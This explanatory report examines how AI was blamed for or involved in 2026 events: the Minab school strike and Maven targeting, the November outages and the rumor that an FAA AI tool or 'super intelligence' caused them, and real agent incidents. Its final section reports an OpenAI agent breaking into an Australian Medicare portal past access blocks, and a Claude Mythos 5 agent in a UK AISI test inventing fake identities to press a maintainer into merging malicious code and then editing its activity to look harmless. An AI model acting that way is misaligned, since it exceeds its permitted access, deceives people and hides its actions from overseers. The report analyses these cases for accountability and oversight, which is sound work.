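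*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that some intelligence analysts had noticed these changes, but that the information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder similarly reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school, and that a replacement for the old database was long delayed.

Three sources told CNN that the software staff use to develop targets had also repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If that is right, staff would have done better to follow the alerts.

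In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined AI as a possible cause, but that new technology was probably not to blame and ordinary human error was more likely. By September, officials familiar with the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that heavy reliance on AI systems and compressed timelines had contributed. Officials may have learned more in between, or they may have been answering a different question.

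These explanations are largely compatible. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had both contributed. The strike required both a wrong record and the failure of every later check on it. The record had been wrong for years before the war, so AI probably did not cause the original error. But if Maven received that record and ranked the building accordingly, the software worked as designed and still helped make the school a target. Reliance on software could also help explain why nobody caught the error, but "over-reliance on AI" describes a human failure as much as a technical one, because it is people who rely on the software.

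A similar mistake happened in 1999 without AI. The CIA used old maps and gave the military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the Minab error, because a simple internet search would have turned up the school. That argument depends on whether anyone had set up the software to search. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often go unchallenged in targeting, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error."

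Nearly all of this evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom may work for the organizations under investigation. It is still too soon to conclude that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong," as Albergotti did on March 18, less than three weeks after the strike.

### What a human decision amounts to

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that the use had not violated the company's policies, because he thought the military had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision."

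The Next Web objects that Amodei cannot know whether the military obeyed the principle if he doesn't know how it used the model. But he could know that Maven's procedures require a person's approval without knowing what Claude contributed. The bigger problem is that the principle is easy to satisfy, since an officer who approves a target after glancing at it for ten seconds has made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, gave a similar reassurance in October, saying he believed a human had made the final call.

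How much a human decision is worth depends largely on how long people have to make it:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each reviewer works ÷ number of targets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 20 people had divided 1,000 targets among themselves beforehand and reviewed them in one eight-hour shift, they would have had just under 10 minutes per target. A hundred people would have had 48 minutes. These staffing numbers are hypothetical, but The New York Times reports that the two main intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. People, not the technology, therefore determined the time available by deciding how many reviewers to assign, how many targets to strike and when to start. They could also have checked the school building years earlier, since it had been a school for about a decade.

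Several of those decisions are on record. Officials told Bloomberg that President Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. He also made Iran's navy a top priority, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had long concentrated on other subjects, such as Iran's missiles. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically scaled it back soon after taking office, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Saying that the AI chose the target, or that a human approved it, omits all of these decisions.

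Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who was Project Maven's founding director, made a related point about speed at a Stanford workshop when he asked, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators now have so little time to review targets that mistakes are certain.

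### Who gains cover from each account

Each explanation draws attention to some people and away from others, whether or not anyone intends it to.

| Account | Who gains cover | What it leaves unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude or Maven chose the school | Commanders and intelligence staff | Who failed to update the record, and who set the pace |
| The intelligence was out of date | Commanders, Palantir and Anthropic | Why later checks failed |
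| Staff ignored warnings | Senior officials and Palantir | Why staff were in such a hurry, and why the system let them continue |
| The military relied too much on AI | Individual analysts | Who decided to rely on it, and what its suppliers had promised |
| A human made the final decision | Palantir and Anthropic | What that person could see, and for how long |

The officer who approved the target could easily become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a record that others had neglected. Intelligence staff could also be unfairly blamed if the inquiry stops at the database, since some of them apparently noticed the school and they did not decide when the war would start.

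Anthropic's position is unusual because not knowing whether Claude contributed to the strike protects the company. Nobody can show that Claude did, and Amodei cannot rule it out. Military secrecy makes this ignorance partly unavoidable, and Anthropic did refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which hurt the company considerably. But it also chose to supply a model for work it could not inspect, and it could reasonably have to explain that choice even if Claude processed nothing about Minab.

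The people with the most to gain from blaming AI don't seem to have done so in public. Trump said on March 7 that Iran had bombed the school, and two days later that he didn't know enough about it. Hegseth said the matter was under investigation. The claim that AI chose the school came mostly from critics of the war or of military AI, who presumably didn't want to excuse the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2026) held the military responsible for failing to take all feasible precautions, whatever had gone wrong inside it, and said the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake."

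### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April. An official said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further examination, according to CNN's account in Egypt Independent. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

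Congress has mostly asked for information. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a further demand on July 13. On November 9, Representative Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. In one of them, Massie alleged that Hegseth's changes to civilian protection had contributed to the deaths, which blames a staffing decision rather than software. A UN fact-finding mission found grounds in September to believe the strike was a war crime, and directed that finding at the United States.

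The most concrete response has been to add more AI. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for refreshing old targets. By November, Palantir was emphasizing civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

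These changes address the stale record and could well have prevented this strike. They would do less about ignored warnings, because a hurried reviewer can dismiss a better alert just as easily. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. He thought the greatest risk was that nobody checks the results afterward, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

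## The outages of November 2026 and the claim that AI caused them

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had major computer failures. Rumors soon spread that AI was to blame, first a new tool at the FAA and then a "super intelligence" that the secretary of homeland security mentioned on television. The Pentagon had still published nothing about Minab after almost nine months, but the FAA explained within three weeks that the worst of these failures had started with a router.

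### Six days of failures

The table lists the main failures and the first explanations for them. Most of this information comes from *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark* (Backus, 2026).

| Date | What failed | First explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 12–13 | Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and other services, worldwide, for nearly 24 hours | A software bug introduced in July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
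| November 13 | Radar and radio links at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centers; the government grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours | A flood of data that destabilized old equipment |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase's online banking and payments, for hours | A software bug; an FBI official traced it to a release from earlier that day |
| November 16 | A United Airlines system that calculates aircraft weight, for more than 90 minutes | A technology problem |
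| November 17 | The NSA's classified internal network, reportedly | None in the first reports |

Apple and the business software company Workday also had outages that week. Downdetector, a site that collects reports of technical problems, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to November 16, the most in any week for a year. But according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), the previous 30 days had brought only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

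The failures affected millions of people, and the operators could not explain them at first, so importance and ambiguity, the two conditions for rumor, were both high. AI agents had broken into real organizations' systems earlier in the year, which made AI a plausible cause.

### The air traffic tool

On November 10, the FAA announced that it would start using an AI-powered system called SMART across the national airspace. Flights stopped three days later. At 5:34 p.m. Eastern time, while planes were still grounded, Grace L. (2026) wrote on the entertainment site Baller Alert, in *FAA AI Tool SMART Rolled Out Days Before Nationwide Ground Stop*, that the tool had just gone live at all 22 centers. The celebrity news site TMZ ran nearly the same headline, *FAA Rolled Out New A.I. Traffic Tool Days Before Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), and added that the timing was "raising some eyebrows."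 By that evening, the newsletter Newshound News (2026) had called the tool "suspect" in *FAA update*.

The two headlines about the rollout were accurate, and neither said that SMART had caused anything, but readers could infer it from the timing. Timing alone is weak evidence. If the FAA made one widely reported change a month, and people found any change in the week before a failure suspicious, nearly a quarter of all failures would look suspicious by chance. The real figure is probably higher because the agency is in the middle of a huge overhaul and changes things all the time.

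According to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), a team in one office near Washington uses the $875 million system to analyze flight schedules, weather forecasts and hundreds of other streams of data. The office sends recommendations to the FAA's command center, which passes them to controllers. SMART does not direct planes, and controllers can accept or reject the recommendations.

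Officials and Air Space Intelligence, the company that designed SMART, denied that it was involved, but they would have had reason to deny it either way. Newshound News emphasized Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's reply when a reporter asked about SMART, "the agency's looking at that", but an official would probably say this about anything a reporter raised. That Friday, Mullin also said there was no indication of a link.

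The suspicion was plausible on its face, since somebody had connected new software to a very old network and the network had then been overwhelmed with data. House Democrats had already asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. In their letter of October 13, they complained that frontline safety staff had had "little to no input" into it and warned that it might invent safety-critical information. These worries are reasonable, but they concern bad advice to controllers, which wouldn't cut off a controller's radar.

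### Mullin's "one guy in the tech industry"

On the evening of November 16, Mullin went on Sean Hannity's Fox News program. Backus reports that Mullin had first asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of his department, whether the outages were a cyberattack. The agency told him it saw no evidence of one and that the incidents appeared unrelated. He then asked someone in the technology industry.

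*Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) gives the fullest wording of what came next. Hannity asked whether people were right to be suspicious of AI. Mullin said he had asked "one guy in the tech industry" what could be causing the outages. He said the man was not Elon Musk and had asked not to be named. "He said I believe it's the SI," Mullin told Hannity. SI stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

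The theory was that companies are installing programs that can write code and repair themselves. Each repair would have side effects, as when a homeowner changes one thing and then has to change everything else, and older systems would be unable to keep up. "That kind of makes sense to me," Mullin said.

In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98 percent certain that they were not a cyberattack, as Neal (2026), in *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’*, also reported. In the famous line, Mullin was repeating someone else's guess, which he found plausible, and he may not have quoted it exactly. Neal found it curious that an industry source would use "super intelligence," a term that has hardly caught on outside the administration.

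Mullin's two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because three companies could each break their own systems by installing hasty AI-written changes, without any common attacker. But he offered no evidence that this had happened at any of them.

The term "SI", for superintelligence, made matters worse. Outside the administration, it usually means a system far more capable than any human. Mullin's contact seems to have been describing coding tools that cause accidents, without suggesting any intent. Viewers who knew only the usual meaning could easily have thought that a vastly intelligent machine was taking down the banks.

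Other outlets changed the story within a day. Newsweek's headline for Edwards' report, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, attributed one man's guess to a government department. The summary of Bolt (2026), *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack*, stated that Mullin had named "AI integration issues" as the likely cause. Neal's opening sentence refers to a "rogue" AI platform, but the word "rogue" appears in none of the quotations from the interview. Lichtenberg attributed "I believe that it's the SI" to Mullin himself. The headline above that article described the White House as "starting to admit" that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", although Mullin had said he was almost sure nobody was attacking anything.

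Most of these articles mention the unnamed contact further down, and Lichtenberg goes on to give the explanations from the FAA, Microsoft and Chase, none of which blamed AI. But the headlines and openings left out these qualifications, much as the first lines about Grok's apology left out the user's request. Like the editors of these articles, Fox's editors kept the part of the interview that suited the story they expected to tell. They presented it as reassurance, and their page for the clip, *Mullin urges Americans to 'breathe' amid tech disruptions* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

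Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and longtime critic of the AI industry, took the interview as a sign that an official had finally broken ranks. He told Lichtenberg that he had "the same intuition as Mullin's contact," but it isn't clear that either of them had seen any logs. Marcus made a stronger point when he doubted that the companies were being fully candid or that anyone had completed an investigation. No investigation was complete as of November 17.

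The better responses were requests for facts. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the cause might be AI, ordinary bugs or old equipment, and suggested finding out before "just saying stuff". The data analyst Nate Silver asked what the government was doing about it if it really thought AI was responsible. Mullin didn't answer that question in his remarks on Fox, and a theory in which programs repair themselves and old systems fail to keep up doesn't identify anyone who should answer it.

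### Suspected bots and uncertain voters

PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, analyzed posts about six of the outages. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that suspected bots wrote roughly 30 percent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. The share was 26 percent for Microsoft's outage and 31 percent for Bank of America's.

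These numbers mean little without knowing how many ordinary posts the same method would attribute to bots. Sabin gives that comparison only for the outage of Workday, a payroll and personnel system, during which suspected bots wrote 34 percent of the conspiracy posts and 27 percent of the others. That is a modest difference of seven percentage points.

There is also the question of what a vendor's "likely bot" label is worth. Sabin's article gives no error rate. The share of posts that a detector flags depends on both kinds of account:

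flagged share = (bots' share × chance of flagging a bot) + (humans' share × chance of flagging a human)

Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of posts by bots but also wrongly flags 20 percent of posts by humans. If bots wrote only about 14 percent of all posts, it would flag 30 percent. These error rates are invented, and PeakMetrics may do much better. But a company that sells monitoring has little reason to underestimate the problem, and outsiders can't check its figures.

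The figures also don't show how much influence the bots had, because a post that nobody reads counts the same as one that a million people read. PeakMetrics thought that most of the bots were trying to game the platforms' algorithms. It saw a few state-aligned foreign accounts but could not say how many bots belonged to governments.

The figures also include rumors that weren't about AI. The most popular theory was simply that the outages were connected. Other posts shared a fake statement attributed to Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, which added to talk of North Korean and Russian hackers.

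PeakMetrics found that speculative posts about Microsoft's outage nearly tripled on the second day, once the outage had lasted more than 12 hours. By then, almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. Allport and Postman would have expected this, since the situation was still ambiguous and the outage had begun to disrupt a second day of work. But the total number of posts may also have grown, and without the first day's share of speculative posts, it is hard to know how much more inclined people had become to speculate.

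The Federal Emergency Management Agency had scheduled a test of the national alert system for the afternoon of November 17. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that fact-checkers at the broadcaster France 24 traced a related rumor about a worldwide blackout to this test. An anonymous cryptocurrency account warned that bank balances would drop to zero that day and urged people to keep their crypto offline. A Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes listed the possibilities as an electromagnetic pulse, a grid shutdown or "an AI takeover", and its maker didn't seem to favor any of them.

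Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, thought that huge numbers of people came to believe AI was behind the outages and that no evidence would change their minds. Greenwood blamed the technology companies and the administration, since people who have heard for years that AI is immensely powerful and dangerous will naturally suspect it when something breaks. That is a sensible explanation of the rumor's appeal, but it doesn't show how many people believed it.

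The polls don't show how many people blamed AI for the outages. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* surveyed 1,050 likely voters on November 18, 19 and 22. It found that 46 percent thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28 percent thought they were a coincidence, and 26 percent weren't sure. None of the reported answers mentions AI. People who suspected a hostile AI might have chosen the cyberattack, but those who thought careless AI coding had broken several systems separately would have had no good answer to choose.

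Rasmussen's poll does suggest that official denials had limited effect. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said on November 17 that there was "no evidence" of any connection between the incidents. Mullin told a House hearing the next day that they were unrelated and not cyberattacks, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. Nearly half of the voters polled still believed there had been an attack. Nobody had asked them before the denials, so the share might have been higher without them. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), a survey from November 20 to 23, found that 65 percent of respondents were worried about major cyberattacks, including 27 percent who were very worried.

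### The router in El Dorado

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the agency's explanation on December 1. The following sequence comes from his testimony, as reported in the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), and from Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

1. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's telecommunications, was moving the network from copper wire to fiber optic cable. On October 21, technicians tried to install a new router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
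2. They came back on November 13. The router still wouldn't configure properly because the fiber line had a flaw. The technician "ultimately forced it through," Bedford said.
3. This set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line, with roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.
4. The flood spread through the network and overwhelmed older equipment. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, controllers at 17 centers had intermittent trouble with radar and radio, at times on both their main and backup lines.
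5. L3Harris blocked the connections from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilized. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

The last step is the best evidence against the SMART rumor. Cutting off two remote sites stopped the trouble, which would be very odd if software in an office near Washington had been causing it. This evidence is much stronger than any of the denials because it doesn't depend on trusting the people who bought or built the tool.

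In a statement on November 30, L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the switch from copper to fiber, and said it had asked the manufacturer, Juniper Networks, to change the software. Juniper had already said that its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer."

All three accounts could be true, since a bad line, mismatched routers and a forced installation may each have been necessary for the flood. They differ on who is accountable. Bedford's account centers on a technician, L3Harris's on another company's router, and Juniper's on the installer. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had blamed either the contractor or faulty equipment within a day of the failure.

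In Elish's terms, the technician would make a convenient moral crumple zone. The technician apparently made a mistake by forcing the installation, but did not design the network or decide how closely to monitor it. One person at a radio site in Arkansas should not have been able to ground most of the country's flights. Tangermann notes that Duffy could not explain why the work was happening on a busy Friday afternoon. Investigators had traced an earlier FAA outage, in 2009, to a router that a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, had misconfigured. Bedford did at least say of himself, "I take full responsibility for it."

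The SMART story gave the wrong cause for a real event. It doesn't seem to have protected anybody from blame, except perhaps L3Harris for one evening. If people had gone on believing it, the contractor would have looked better and the FAA worse, since the agency had chosen to deploy SMART. But Duffy was criticizing L3Harris by the following day.

### Flaws that AI finds and people rush to fix

AI may have contributed to some of the outages in another way. AI models have become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so organizations are hurrying to fix their systems before attackers reach them. Each fix changes a working system and may break it. Walker describes this race and adds that AI lets engineers write code faster than reviewers can check it.

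The effect could be large even if AI never touches the system that fails. Suppose a company installs 1,000 changes a month and one in 500 causes an outage, for a total of two outages. If it doubles the number of changes and tests them half as well, so that one in 250 causes an outage, it has eight. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organizations are "cutting out the cross checks" to work faster and more cheaply. Managers decide whether to keep those checks.

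It is unclear how far this explains the November outages. Walker writes that most of them "have been attributed to software patching", but the causes listed in the same article don't support that. Chase's bug arrived with a new software release, which may or may not have been a security fix. Microsoft's bug dated from July, and the company said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused its outage. The ground stop came from replacing old wiring, which the FAA needed to do anyway.

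Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, doubted that AI had much to do with the outages. She called them cascading failures, a decades-old problem, and compared them to a broken traffic light that backs up cars until the whole neighborhood is stuck. Her description fits the Microsoft and FAA outages well. It doesn't rule out the patching explanation, because a hurried patch could cause the first failure in a cascade.

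There was some truth in what Mullin passed on. Changing one part of a complicated system does affect other parts, and AI has increased the number of changes. But in Walker's account, people are making many of those changes because they fear what attackers might do with AI. His account doesn't require a program that rewrites itself, let alone a superintelligence.

### Hearings and a $50 billion request

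On November 17, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries asked for briefings on the outages, saying it was unclear whether there was "some malignant activity." Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages weren't connected. At the House hearing on November 18, officials testified that there was no indication of coordinated attacks, CBS News reported in *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*.

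By the time Bedford testified on December 1, the router had become the main subject. The Senate Commerce Committee's aviation panel scheduled its own hearing, "Preventing the Next Ground Stop", for December 2, where Duffy was due to answer questions about money. After the ground stop, he had nearly doubled his request for funds to overhaul air traffic control, to $50 billion. Congress had provided $12.5 billion the year before, and several key lawmakers said it might not approve the full request.

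These responses followed from the actual failure, not from the rumor. The FAA stopped installing new Juniper routers and switched off the function that had caused the flood on more than 60 others. L3Harris promised better monitoring. The Associated Press's account of the December 1 hearing mentions no AI bill or rule, and Democrats requested an audit of SMART a month before the ground stop, so the rumor didn't prompt that request. The audit is still worth doing, because SMART didn't cause the November outages but its advice to controllers may or may not be good.

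Trump said the heart of the problem was that the air traffic system is "ancient", and the administration uses this to argue for the extra money. That explanation is only partly right. Old equipment let the flood spread, but the flood began during an upgrade, when somebody installed a new router on a line where an earlier attempt had failed. Spending $50 billion on modernization would mean many more installations like the one in El Dorado, and lawmakers could reasonably ask who will check them.

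## AI agents that did act without permission, and the argument over the word rogue

AI did not ground the flights in November 2026, but people had reason to suspect it. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute had all disclosed that AI agents had attacked real systems or real people during tests. Unlike the story of the drone that killed its operator, these incidents really happened. Two cases from that summer have an unusually full public record. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal. In the other, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented several people to help it get malicious code into a public software project.

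### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's research team had an agent search the internet for information on public spending on medicines, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI said that this happened while it was training a model for internal use, without the safeguards on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The search may therefore have been one of many training tasks, and no one may have needed the answer.

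Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline of the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it got into the statistics service of Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the service, that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* adds that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks on the way.

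OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything, and the portal holds only non-sensitive information. The incident did little harm, but there was a considerable delay before anybody was told about it.

| Stage (Australian dates) | Length | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | OpenAI monitoring its agents while they ran |
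| From the internal record to OpenAI's email, August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI sending a preliminary warning |
| From the email to the prime minister's office, September 10 to 19 | 9 days | Services Australia reading and passing on the email sooner |
| From the prime minister's office to the public, September 19 to 24 | 5 days | The government announcing it sooner |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of these 97 days. It discovered the breach only because an incident in July had prompted it to look back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." It then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at 2:42 a.m., and staff first saw the message in a daily check the following afternoon. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account.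 Waiting is reasonable when preparing a report, but it is a poor way to warn somebody about a security hole in their server.

### Invented people on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents attack them. According to OpenAI (2026), one of whose models took part, the agents were told to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

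AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, acknowledges that staff had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

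In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages directly, some of which contained harmful code.

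The agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind, and continued its work on a public website. Agents on Moltbook, by contrast, had talked about secret cooperation but barely responded to one another.

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and they stopped every run within an hour. By then a human maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no real-world harm but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it. It published its account a week after the alert, whereas OpenAI had taken four weeks to send an email about a breach it had already recorded.

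The counts by model help to separate the effect of the setup from the effect of the model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21 percent) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3 percent) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If internet access and missing filters had been enough to cause this behavior, the other five models should have shown some of it. So Anthropic's training of Mythos 5 probably contributed, along with AISI's choices. The comparison is rough, though, because the other models may have been less capable, and the nine runs were not independent, since some agents were reusing what others had left.

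### How officials responded

By October 16, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These cases are separate from AISI's 19 actions. Disclosure has depended heavily on the companies, because they hold the logs. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI discussed one incident publicly only after Reuters had reported it. The company then said its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior.

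A company can miss break-ins by its own AI models even when it searches for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins by Claude models, which the company disclosed on July 30. The scan missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

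Australia reacted most directly. Albanese called the situation "unacceptable", ordered an urgent review, and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offense that police should investigate. The government also set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which it was working on before the breach. OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Australia to face lawmakers on October 6 and conceded that the company had mishandled the incident, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

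The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Next Web noted that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the EU's AI law, which could be an obstacle.

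None of these authorities treated the agent as the party that had to answer. Coverage of the same events was less consistent.

### The case against "rogue"

AISI never calls an agent "rogue" in its post. Two days later, a subheading above *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) quoted the institute as saying that the models "went rogue." *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) covered the British case and another that OpenAI had disclosed that day. "Escaped" is wrong for both. AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose and stated that no agent had tried to break out of its test environment.

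In the other case, a testing company called Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, then connected them to the internet by mistake. The invented name of their target happened to match a real website, so a model attacked that site, which it could reach without escaping the test environment.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, of the University of Sussex, objects to words like "rogue" because he thinks they make AI harder to control. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC that in "the Anthropic case" the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." Seth probably meant the break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed on July 30. If so, his description is mostly fair. In those tests too, Claude had been told to expect a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems.

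Ahmed argues that if people believe agents act autonomously, human responsibility for building them "dissipates," which suits the companies. The AI researcher Kate Crawford calls the wider problem *accountability laundering* and compares it to a shell game. When something goes wrong, people ask whether the designer, the deployer, the business customer or the end user is responsible, and each of them can reply that nobody really knows yet.

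In the British case, Anthropic can blame AISI's settings, AISI can blame Anthropic's training, and both can blame the model. OpenAI has much less room to shift blame in the Medicare case, because it trained the model, gave it the task, ran it without the usual safeguards and failed to notice what it did. Calling that agent rogue therefore hides more about who was responsible. A summary line for The Straits Times' story describes "a rogue OpenAI model" that "had bypassed safeguards." The writer may have meant the website's defenses, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had its usual safeguards in place and the model got past them.

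"Rogue" also gives a misleading idea of what went wrong. AISI concluded that the agent did all of this to complete the task it had been set, whereas the word suggests someone who has stopped serving their employer to pursue their own ends. An employee who forges signatures to meet a sales target is still working toward the employer's goal, so a manager who wants to prevent another forgery should start with the target and the lack of checks.

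Some critics go further and call such talk marketing, as Quanta Magazine did with the earlier stories about scheming models. Alspach's headline, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026), could be read as praise. OpenAI's statement on the tests by AISI and Irregular also sounds slightly promotional, since it lists "the advancing capabilities of the recent models" among the causes.

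But marketing is a poor explanation for these disclosures. A company hoping for publicity would not bury the news in an overnight email to a tip line, or wait for Reuters to publish first. AISI has no model to sell, although reports of danger help justify its existence. OpenAI's statement on the British tests also doesn't contain the word "rogue", which newspapers added to the story.

### What plain wording can hide

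The argument for stronger language is that somebody has to report what the agent did. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and hacked another company, *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), stated, "No human directed this intrusion." "Escape" was accurate for that incident, which shows that the word itself isn't the problem. A reporter can test whether it is accurate by checking whether there was a barrier and whether the model got through it.

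The main finding is that the Medicare and GitHub agents also did things nobody had requested. An agent told to look up spending on medicines broke into a server, and another told to attack a simulated network lied to a stranger. Calling the second agent's behavior a malfunction is accurate in a sense, but it leaves out that the agent kept changing its methods to get past obstacles, including a person's objections. Unlike a software bug, it also went back and tidied up its earlier messages when someone got suspicious.

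Agency is a useful word for this behavior, and it doesn't imply feelings or a wish to be free. As with Heider and Simmel's triangles, it is shorter and more informative to describe intentions, as in "the agent used fake identities to deceive a maintainer", than to describe the behavior as text prediction.

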